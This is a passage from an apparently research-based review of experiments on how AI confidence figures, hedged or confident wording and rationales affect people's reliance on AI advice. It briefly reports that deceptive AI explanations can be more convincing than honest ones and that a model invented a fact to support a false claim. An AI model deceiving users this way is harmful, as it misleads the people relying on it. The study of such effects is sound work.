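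Confidence only weakly predicted whether a team would change its answer. A researcher who watched the recordings judged that when teams revised their answers, 54.8% of the decisions rested on agreement between the AIs, 35.0% on the players' own knowledge, 4.4% on explanations and 2.2% on confidence. The players had good reason to ignore the confidence figures, because decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time. The 16 agents came from different builders, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

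Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues in the question. In one game, the players saw an answer matching their own with 95% confidence and a different one with 80% confidence. They correctly chose the second because its explanation cited the text of the question.

Another question was to name the element midway between boron (atomic number 5) and fluorine (9) in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The first agent's explanation had the right method but an arithmetic error, which a player can find by counting from 5 to 9. The team kept its own correct answer, nitrogen.

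Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or wording similar to the question, although coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question better predicted whether the AI was right. Agreement could mislead them too. When a team began with a wrong answer and one agent repeated it, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

Gor and colleagues observed these decisions without randomly assigning explanations, so the agents may have cited clues more often on questions that were easier to settle. Every answer also came with an explanation, so there was no group with minimal explanations for comparison. The teams also had two agents to compare, and when the agents disagreed, the players knew that at least one was wrong, a warning that the user of a single confident system doesn't get.

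### How many confident errors the studies contain

None of these studies reports the decisive comparison in its main results, although three of them collected the data for it.

| Study | People | Explanations compared | Confident errors | Minimal against detailed on those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 81 | Confidence, feature weights or neither | About 4 expected per group of 9, above 90% | Not reported |
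| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 recruited | Confidence alone, or with one or two answers explained | 1 of 25 confident answers in each review task | Collected but not reported |
| Papantonis and Belle | 112 | Four cumulative levels of assistance | Number not given | Not reported |
| Cau and Spano, reanalysis | 242 | Local or model-centric explanation | Left out | No minimal group |
| Cau and Spano, loans | 288 | Confidence alone, or with one of four explanations | 2 of 4 confident answers | Collected but not tested |
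| Warren and colleagues | 208 | Certainty alone, or with one of two explanations | 2 of 4 confident answers | Collected but combined with other cases |
| Gor and colleagues | 23 | Every answer explained | Number not given | No minimal group |

As in the simulators, the main obstacle is that confident errors are rare when confidence is calibrated. Suppose users accept 40% of confident errors with a minimal explanation and 30% with a detailed one. An experimenter would need about 350 decisions on confident errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if every decision were independent. If the system reports 95% confidence and is calibrated, it takes about 7,000 confident decisions per group to produce that many errors.

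The loan and fact-checking experiments avoided this problem by selecting cases so that half of the confident advice was wrong. That gave each group roughly 100 to 140 decisions on confident errors, but it also made high confidence a poor guide to whether the AI was right. In the loan experiment, the AI was right about two of the four loans with high confidence and about three of the four with low confidence. Participants had practised on eight loans with the same mix and learned the right answer each time, so they could have noticed this pattern. High confidence still more than tripled the odds that they would follow the AI's advice.

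## Experiments in which the reported confidence is wrong

In the loan and fact-checking experiments, high confidence was a poor guide because of the cases the researchers happened to choose. Other researchers have made confidence misleading on purpose. They keep the system's answers the same and change only the reported confidence, so any difference in which answers people accept comes from that change.

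In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI identified 70% of the photos correctly in every group, but its average reported confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the task.

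| AI's average confidence | Switched to its right answers | Switched to its wrong answers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | 29.6% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 27.0% | 28.2% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26.8% | 41.3% | 7.2 points |

(The switching rates appear to be shares of all the photos the AI got right or wrong, including those on which the participant already agreed with it. The gains in accuracy only add up on that reading.)

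Raising the AI's reported confidence by ten points made people adopt nearly 50% more wrong answers, but no more right ones. They may have had few right answers left to adopt. People working alone got about 65% of these photos right, so they probably began wrong on about 7 of the 21 that the AI got right. With the calibrated AI, they already switched to the right answer on between 5 and 6 photos. Lowering the reported confidence made people pass up good advice without protecting them from errors.

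Few participants noticed that the reported confidence was wrong. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI called it overconfident, less than the one third expected if they had chosen at random among the three options. Their trust ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the other groups.

### When correcting the figure seems to change nothing

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, came to a seemingly quite different conclusion, that calibrating a model's probabilities changed neither trust nor how closely people's actions followed the predictions. They asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast of rain, and 175 people how likely they were to approve loans. Some saw the model's original probabilities and others saw calibrated ones.

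But the measure of action was a correlation, which can't detect a uniform shift. Suppose a model reports 90% when it should report 80%, and 70% when it should report 60%. Someone who believes the inflated figures will cancel too many picnics, yet her actions will correlate just as strongly with the predictions. So the result doesn't show that people were unaffected by inflated confidence.

Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people act on 90% as though it were 80%, the display should give 90% when the true chance is 80%. In both tasks, people's actions correlated more strongly with these adjusted predictions than with predictions that were only calibrated. Some of the increase may be arithmetic, since moving figures towards the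 extremes spreads them out, which can raise a correlation by itself. But the correlation was lower in a control group that saw similarly spread figures unrelated to the outcomes, so arithmetic can't explain all of the increase.

The correction deliberately overstates confidence when it is already high. Nizri and colleagues cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people would otherwise reject too much good advice. In the city-photo task, however, overstatement cut the benefit of the AI by more than a third. A confidence figure that makes users follow the system more often also makes them more likely to follow it when it reports high confidence but is wrong.

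Some users are hard to mislead. When the trivia teams studied by Gor and colleagues began with a right answer, AI advice led them to abandon it only 1.7% of the time. These teams had knowledge of their own, which people consulting an AI often lack.

### Confident human advisers

Psychologists studied the same problem with human advisers before AI systems reported confidence to the public. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the third they also credited him with more correct judgments. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser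 knows more and is right more often.

The preference for confident sources can reverse once errors come to light. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake damages a witness's credibility more if the witness was sure of it. In one case described by the British Psychological Society, people found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then preferred the less confident witness. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence of how well it matches accuracy.

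In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when that evidence is hard to get. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with advice from someone who had supposedly seen the whole body. Advisers were either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five, by at least 20 pounds. Their confidence was set independently of their accuracy, at about 95% or about 30%. The table gives the weight of advice, where 1 means adopting the adviser's estimate in full.

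| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, people did not follow confident advisers significantly more closely than unconfident ones. Without it, they followed confident advisers much more closely, whether the advisers were right or wrong.

How credible people found an adviser also did not match how much the adviser influenced them. When feedback was free, people rated the confident, wrong adviser the least credible. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people whose adviser had been wrong five times in a row still moved more than halfway towards the advice on average.

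### Learning what the figure means

If people lose trust in advisers whose confidence turns out to be unjustified, users might learn to correct for a biased system without help. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Learning to Trust*. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for a second. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous, with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and were told immediately whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence figure could help. The AI was right half the time.

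Each participant saw one of four kinds of signal. The typical figures below follow from the distributions that generated them.

| Signal | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 | Wrong answers accepted, first 10 | Wrong answers accepted, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 48% | 18% |
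| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 62% | 19% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | Not given | Not given |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 68% | 35% |

People shown the overconfident signal accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first, but by the end they accepted hardly more than people shown the standard signal. People learned quickly, with each trial raising the odds of a correct judgment by 5% to 7% in a session of about nine minutes. The reversed signal, on which higher confidence meant that the AI was less likely to be right, was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

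Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two parts. The first is a rule for turning the reported confidence, c, into the user's own belief that the AI is right, v:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c))

The logarithms put both probabilities on a scale where 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2. Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers belief at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, w, is how strongly belief responds to the reported confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the reported confidence at face value. Participants began with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they treated a report of 50% as 65% and a report of 90% as 89%.

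The second part is a learning rule. After each trial, the user compares the outcome g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with her belief v, and the difference, g − v, is the surprise. Baseline trust changes by a learning rate times the surprise, and sensitivity changes by another learning rate times the surprise times log(c/(1 − c)). The rates can differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a user of the overconfident AI has baseline trust b = 0.6 and sensitivity w = 0.6. The AI reports 90% confidence, which she reads as an 87% chance of being right, but its answer is wrong, so the surprise is −0.87. With the average learning rates estimated for that group after a wrong answer (0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity), b falls to 0.20 and w to 0.50. Next time, she'll read 90% as 79%. She'll also read 50% as 55% instead of 65%, because most of the change is in baseline trust.

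The people who mastered the reversed signal differed from those who didn't mainly in how fast their sensitivity changed. After a wrong answer, their learning rate for sensitivity was about 30 times that of the others. Across all participants, the model's predictions matched 75% of judgments.

By the end, the overconfident group had an average b of −1.9 and a w of about 2.8. With those values, they read 50% as 13%, a sensible discount, but they read 90% as 99%, so they had learned to believe the AI's highest figures more than they did at the start.

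Participants in this experiment learned where to put a cut-off, and this worked because a good cut-off separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The distributions imply that answers reported at 70% were right only about a quarter of the time, while those at 80% were right about 95% of the time and those at 90% almost always. Each participant saw about 25 wrong answers, but wrong answers with reported confidence of 80% or more averaged only one for every three participants. With the overconfident scout, even a user who has learned to read its 95% as 75% has no cut-off that will tell her which of those buildings are dangerous.

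### After a run of confident errors

An older experiment did expose people to confident errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used 60 questions with fictional premises, so that participants could not already know the answers. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the answer was right. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, after the first ten questions, it gave a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence and then went back to normal.

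| Confident errors in the run | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error did not significantly change people's bets, but three or more did. After runs of five or more, people recovered much of their ability to tell right answers from wrong, but they hardly raised their bets. This was too cautious, because the AI was as good as it had been before the errors, though people had no way of knowing that the run had ended.

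In a version that mixed mathematics with trivia, confident errors on one type of question cut bets on that type by 0.94 cents and also cut bets on the other type by 0.53 cents. Correct answers reported with low confidence did less harm than confident errors.

Experience with the scout's errors can therefore lower trust too much as well as too little. Someone who has seen the scout miss gunmen while reporting high confidence may start to doubt its reports about chemicals, even if its chemical sensor works perfectly.

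### The user's own confidence

Users who feel unsure have a reason to check, and the system's confidence may make them feel less unsure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40, first alone, then with an AI, and then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence also averaged 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time throughout.

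During the round with the AI, people's confidence in their own first answers moved closer to the AI's average confidence, and it stayed closer after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback on accuracy weakened this effect. In the first round, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation was no longer detectable in the later rounds.

The experiment can't show whether people move towards the figure they see, because all participants saw the same AI. People who began far above 80% came down and people who began far below it went up, but extreme answers often drift towards the middle when researchers measure the same people twice. A second group with an AI that reported 65% would have settled the question. Advice may also raise confidence whatever figure comes with it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative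 AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people randomly assigned to receive AI advice on a planning task gained more confidence in themselves than people who received none.

The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is more directly relevant to minimal explanations. Participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, and its certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did. Explanations had no significant effect on their confidence.

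For most participants in the income task, moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. During the round with the AI, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy justified, but less confident than the AI. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration took less of its advice, both good and bad. Taking on the AI's confidence may therefore make some users more stubborn, rather than more likely to accept confident errors.

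### Why experience may not be enough

The participants in the dot experiment worked out how reliable the reported confidence was, but they learned the truth after every trial and saw an error on every second one. Users of a system accurate enough to report high confidence have far fewer errors to learn from. This weakens a possible defence of minimal explanations, that users will work out for themselves how often a system is right when it reports 95% confidence.

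Suppose a careful user records every outcome and wants an 80% chance of detecting that confidence is too high, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. She would need roughly this many outcomes:

| Reported confidence | Actual accuracy | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 15 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
| 99% | 98% | 800 |
| 99.5% | 99% | 1,600 |

She would soon notice that the scout is overconfident. But a system that reports 99.5% confidence and makes twice as many errors as that implies could go undetected for years, especially if she learns the outcome of only one decision in ten and so has to wait for 16,000 decisions to collect the 1,600 outcomes she needs. Feedback is also often late or ambiguous. A programmer who accepts an AI agent's change may find the resulting bug months later and never connect it to the change.

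Users also tend not to check confident advisers, where checking would teach them most. When Sah and colleagues sold feedback, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy did not affect how much they bought. Feedback cost one lottery ticket and a photograph could earn at most two, so declining it was often reasonable. But people who declined it followed confident advisers twice as closely as unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who bought it followed both about equally. Participants chose whether to buy, so other differences between buyers and non-buyers may explain part of this contrast.

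A designer could instead warn users about the bias. In a second city-photo experiment, Li and colleagues told 126 new participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answers to ten practice photos. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem. They switched to its wrong answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% without a warning, but they also switched to its right answers less often, 19.6% of the time compared with 26.8%. Their gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, not significantly better than the 7.2 without a warning.

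They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were as good as before. The warning's wording may partly explain this. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. A more precise warning, such as "when this AI says 80%, it is right 70% of the time", might have worked better. But accurate information doesn't always change behaviour. In an experiment on judging from photographs whether people were over 21, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that information about the AI's accuracy improved participants' beliefs about it but barely changed how far they moved towards its recommendations.

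## Language-model experiments: confident wording and longer rationales

Users can learn to discount a misleading confidence figure, but language models usually answer without one, so users have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. If someone asks for the capital of Kiribati, a model might write "It's definitely Tarawa", "I'm not sure, but it could be Tarawa" or "The capital is Tarawa". "Definitely" is a strengthener, a word or phrase that expresses near certainty. "I'm not sure, but" is a hedge, which expresses doubt. The third answer contains neither and is a plain assertion. The model may also add a rationale, and users may take its length or fluency as a sign of knowledge.

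Even the scout's short report mixes these signals. "I think the building is safe" is a hedge, but "I am 95% confident" removes most of the doubt.

### Strengtheners and plain assertions

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an AI's answer after various opening phrases, including these:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
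|---|---|
| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four people, too few to mean much, but the figures across all the phrases range from nobody to almost everybody.

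In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include a comment such as "It must be C" with each answer. They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, with only the beginning of an AI's response to each, such as "It is most likely". The participants chose whether to use the response or look up the answer later. On average, they relied on 65% of the responses that began with strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty.

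Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as this reliance rate multiplied by the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o, about 15% of strongly worded answers were wrong, so the risk is roughly 0.65 × 0.15, or 0.10. This means users accept about 10 wrong answers in every 100 strongly worded ones.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
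| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The error rates come from 2024 models. If a newer model were wrong in only 3% of its strongly worded answers, the same reliance rate would give a risk of 2%. But better models don't make people more careful, and people might rely on them more.

The multiplication also assumes that users accept wrong answers as often as right ones. Users in the experiment had no way to reject wrong answers more often, because they never saw the answers. A user who does see an answer will probably check it if it is implausible, such as the claim that the capital of Kiribati is "definitely Paris".

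A reliance rate of 65% is also not obviously too high. If 85 of 100 strongly worded answers are right, someone who looks up 35 of them at random will check about 30 right answers to catch about 5 wrong ones. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how harmful an error would be, as in the decision model.

The risk measure leaves out how often a model uses strong wording. Among answers that included an expression of confidence, GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of the English ones and 53% of the German ones. In Japanese, 59% of these answers were hedged, so at most 41% were strongly worded. When this frequency is included, users would accept a strongly worded error in about 5% of German answers and at most 5% of Japanese ones, so Japanese no longer stands out. But hedges gave less protection in Japanese than in English, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often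 in Japanese.

People relied on plain assertions even more than on assertions with strengtheners. Leaving the confidence out of a minimal explanation therefore doesn't make it neutral, because people may rely more on "The building is safe" than on "I'm certain the building is safe".

### What a hedge can do

For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and everyone could search the internet. The AI answered four of the eight questions correctly. In two groups, some of its answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

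| Group | People | Final answer matched the AI's | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with the unhedged AI. However, the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so it's unclear how much the word "I" mattered. It may have affected how people explained the doubt. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed it to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones.

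The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether the answer was right. Hedging could still improve people's accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, and almost any extra caution helps with an AI that unreliable. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedging an answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A system that deserves high confidence is right far more often than that, so it needs to hedge mainly when it is wrong.

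People still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that included a first-person hedge. If a system hedges some of its answers, users may take the others as confident, including wrong ones that contain no words expressing certainty. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

### Longer rationales

A longer rationale might give users something to check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. In one experiment, the wording and length of the answers varied, and 179 of the study's 301 participants estimated the probability that each answer to an exam or trivia question was right. Each response expressed confidence as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The shortest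 responses gave only this wording and the answer, in about 9 words. Short rationales had a median length of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the rationale was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 0.54 for answers of about a hundred words with long rationales and 0.57 for nine-word answers with no rationale, so people did only slightly better than guessing in both cases. The statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two.

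Most participants knew little about the subjects, and those answering trivia questions were told not to look anything up, so they could hardly check a rationale's claims. A physicist reading about colliding carts, or a doctor reading about a patient, has more knowledge to check them against.

The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers carried better information than their text conveyed. In another experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations and scored about 0.6 on the same measure, while the internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

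Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that words its answers to match its confidence, by keeping only the estimates for responses whose wording happened to fit the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when it was low. These estimates were better calibrated and more accurate at separating right answers from wrong ones. But as in the early income experiment, knowing which answers to doubt didn't improve people's own answers to the questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on about 39% of those questions.

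Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation can sound more confident than its internal probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A model also generates text one piece at a time, so once it has produced an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it. In either case, the rationale supports the answer and may leave out reasons to doubt it.

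Longer explanations don't always increase trust. In the pancake-robot survey, full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, and *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* cites a similar finding by Kaptein and colleagues that explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation. Fluency may account for some of the difference, since a fluent paragraph is easier to read than a list of beliefs and preferences. Neither experiment varied fluency separately.

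### Persuasive and mistaken rationales

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasively rationales were worded while keeping their length similar. They had 320 people predict either incomes or whether students would pass a course. In each of 20 cases, everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and learned the right answer afterward. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a rationale in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

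Neutral rationales significantly increased people's reliance on the model compared with showing its prediction alone, but the increase seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive rationales. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive rationales would increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't rise because reliance on wrong predictions increased as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. If a model is right 70% of the time, accuracy stays the same when reliance on its wrong predictions rises by 7 points for every 3 points on its right ones. The experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

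These rationales were good-faith arguments for the model's actual prediction. According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a system that gives deceptive explanations can be more convincing than an honest one and can strengthen belief in misinformation.

An older experiment shows that people can judge claims badly when a rationale supports the wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

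| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were about as accurate with ChatGPT's explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people who had no help. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the rationale and how much from the verdict.

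Some rationales contradicted the verdicts they were meant to support. ChatGPT said the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York was false, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers who noticed the contradiction rejected the verdict, which they could not have done if they had seen only the word "false". Such contradictions accounted for 41% of the cases in which people who saw only the explanation judged the claim correctly even though the explanation was wrong. If newer models contradict themselves less often, users will have this clue less often.

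Explanations that argued both sides reduced overreliance. Users' accuracy rose by 21 percentage points when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but fell by 14 when it was right. Without a verdict to follow, many users chose the more convincing argument, and the model could argue convincingly for a false claim by inventing a fact. One supporting argument ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins, as the false claim required, although he was fifth.

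At these rates, having the model argue both sides improves users' overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, arguing both sides would lower their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Users would still catch more of the model's errors, which could justify the loss if those errors were serious enough.

### Reasons that carry no information

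Suppose the scout reports, "The building is safe because my assessment found no danger." This looks like a minimal explanation, but the reason only repeats the decision. Psychologists call such reasons placebic, by analogy with a placebo.

The term comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the paper's first experiment, a researcher approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. The favour was small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if they had more.

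| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 (60%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues infer that people follow a script for small favours, agreeing when given any reason, and start to think about the reason when the favour requires effort. The groups were small, and one of the two researchers making the requests knew the hypothesis. People may also have found the longer request more polite. Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985) is a partial replication of the study.

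Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real explanations, including how certain the system was.

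Four people given placebic explanations and four given real ones chose the salad, while nobody without explanations did. Those with real explanations said they had followed the system's high certainty. On most questions about trust, the median answers with placebic and real explanations were the same. But when asked directly whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, six people with real explanations strongly agreed, compared with three with placebic explanations and none without explanations.

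With ten people in each group, a split at least as uneven as four to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic text also had some content. It said the recommended meal would give "the best result" because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have responded to that claim rather than to the text being phrased as a reason.

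Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several earlier studies. In one, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human.

Explanations can also backfire when they seem weak or wrong. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that, in an image-classification task, people underestimated a system's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never raised people's stated trust, and that explanations unfaithful to the system lowered trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but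 bogus explanations for an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won or lost. Fewer people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuitions.

A minimal explanation can therefore sometimes gain trust just by having the form of a reason. This seems most likely when the user has no opinion of her own and the reason contains nothing she can recognise as wrong. For example, "My assessment found no danger" gives her nothing to check, whereas she may be able to see that "My camera shows an empty front room" is wrong because someone is at the window.

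In the copying machine experiment, the large favour made saying yes more effortful. With an autonomous system, saying yes is usually the easy option, even when an error could be fatal, so the experiment doesn't show that people will see through empty reasons when the stakes are high. The teammate who believes the scout saves herself the trouble of putting on protective gear, so her choice resembles the small favour in effort but carries far more risk. Eiband and colleagues left high-risk decisions to future work.

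They also recommend comparing real explanations with both placebic ones and no explanation. Otherwise, if "safe, because there are no traces of chemicals" wins more trust than "safe", an experimenter can't tell whether the stated reason or just the word "because" made the difference. Experiments on long rationales need the same control, with filler of equal length, since people in the trivia and exam experiment gave higher estimates when the text was longer, even though the extra length didn't help them judge the answers.

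## Trials and field experiments with professionals

Most of the people in those experiments knew too little about the subject to check an AI's reasons. Professionals should do better, because they can compare those reasons with what they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving the same kinds of AI assistance to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

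Each person judged 12 photographs of skin, with and without help from an AI. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of help:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence (the basic version)
- a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a written explanation of the prediction by GPT-4V, an early language model that can interpret images

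The basic version described in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gave the AI's answer and a confidence figure but no reason. It was therefore a minimal explanation, although the article describes it as the answer alone.

### Lay people

The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI correctly classified 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

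| Help | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
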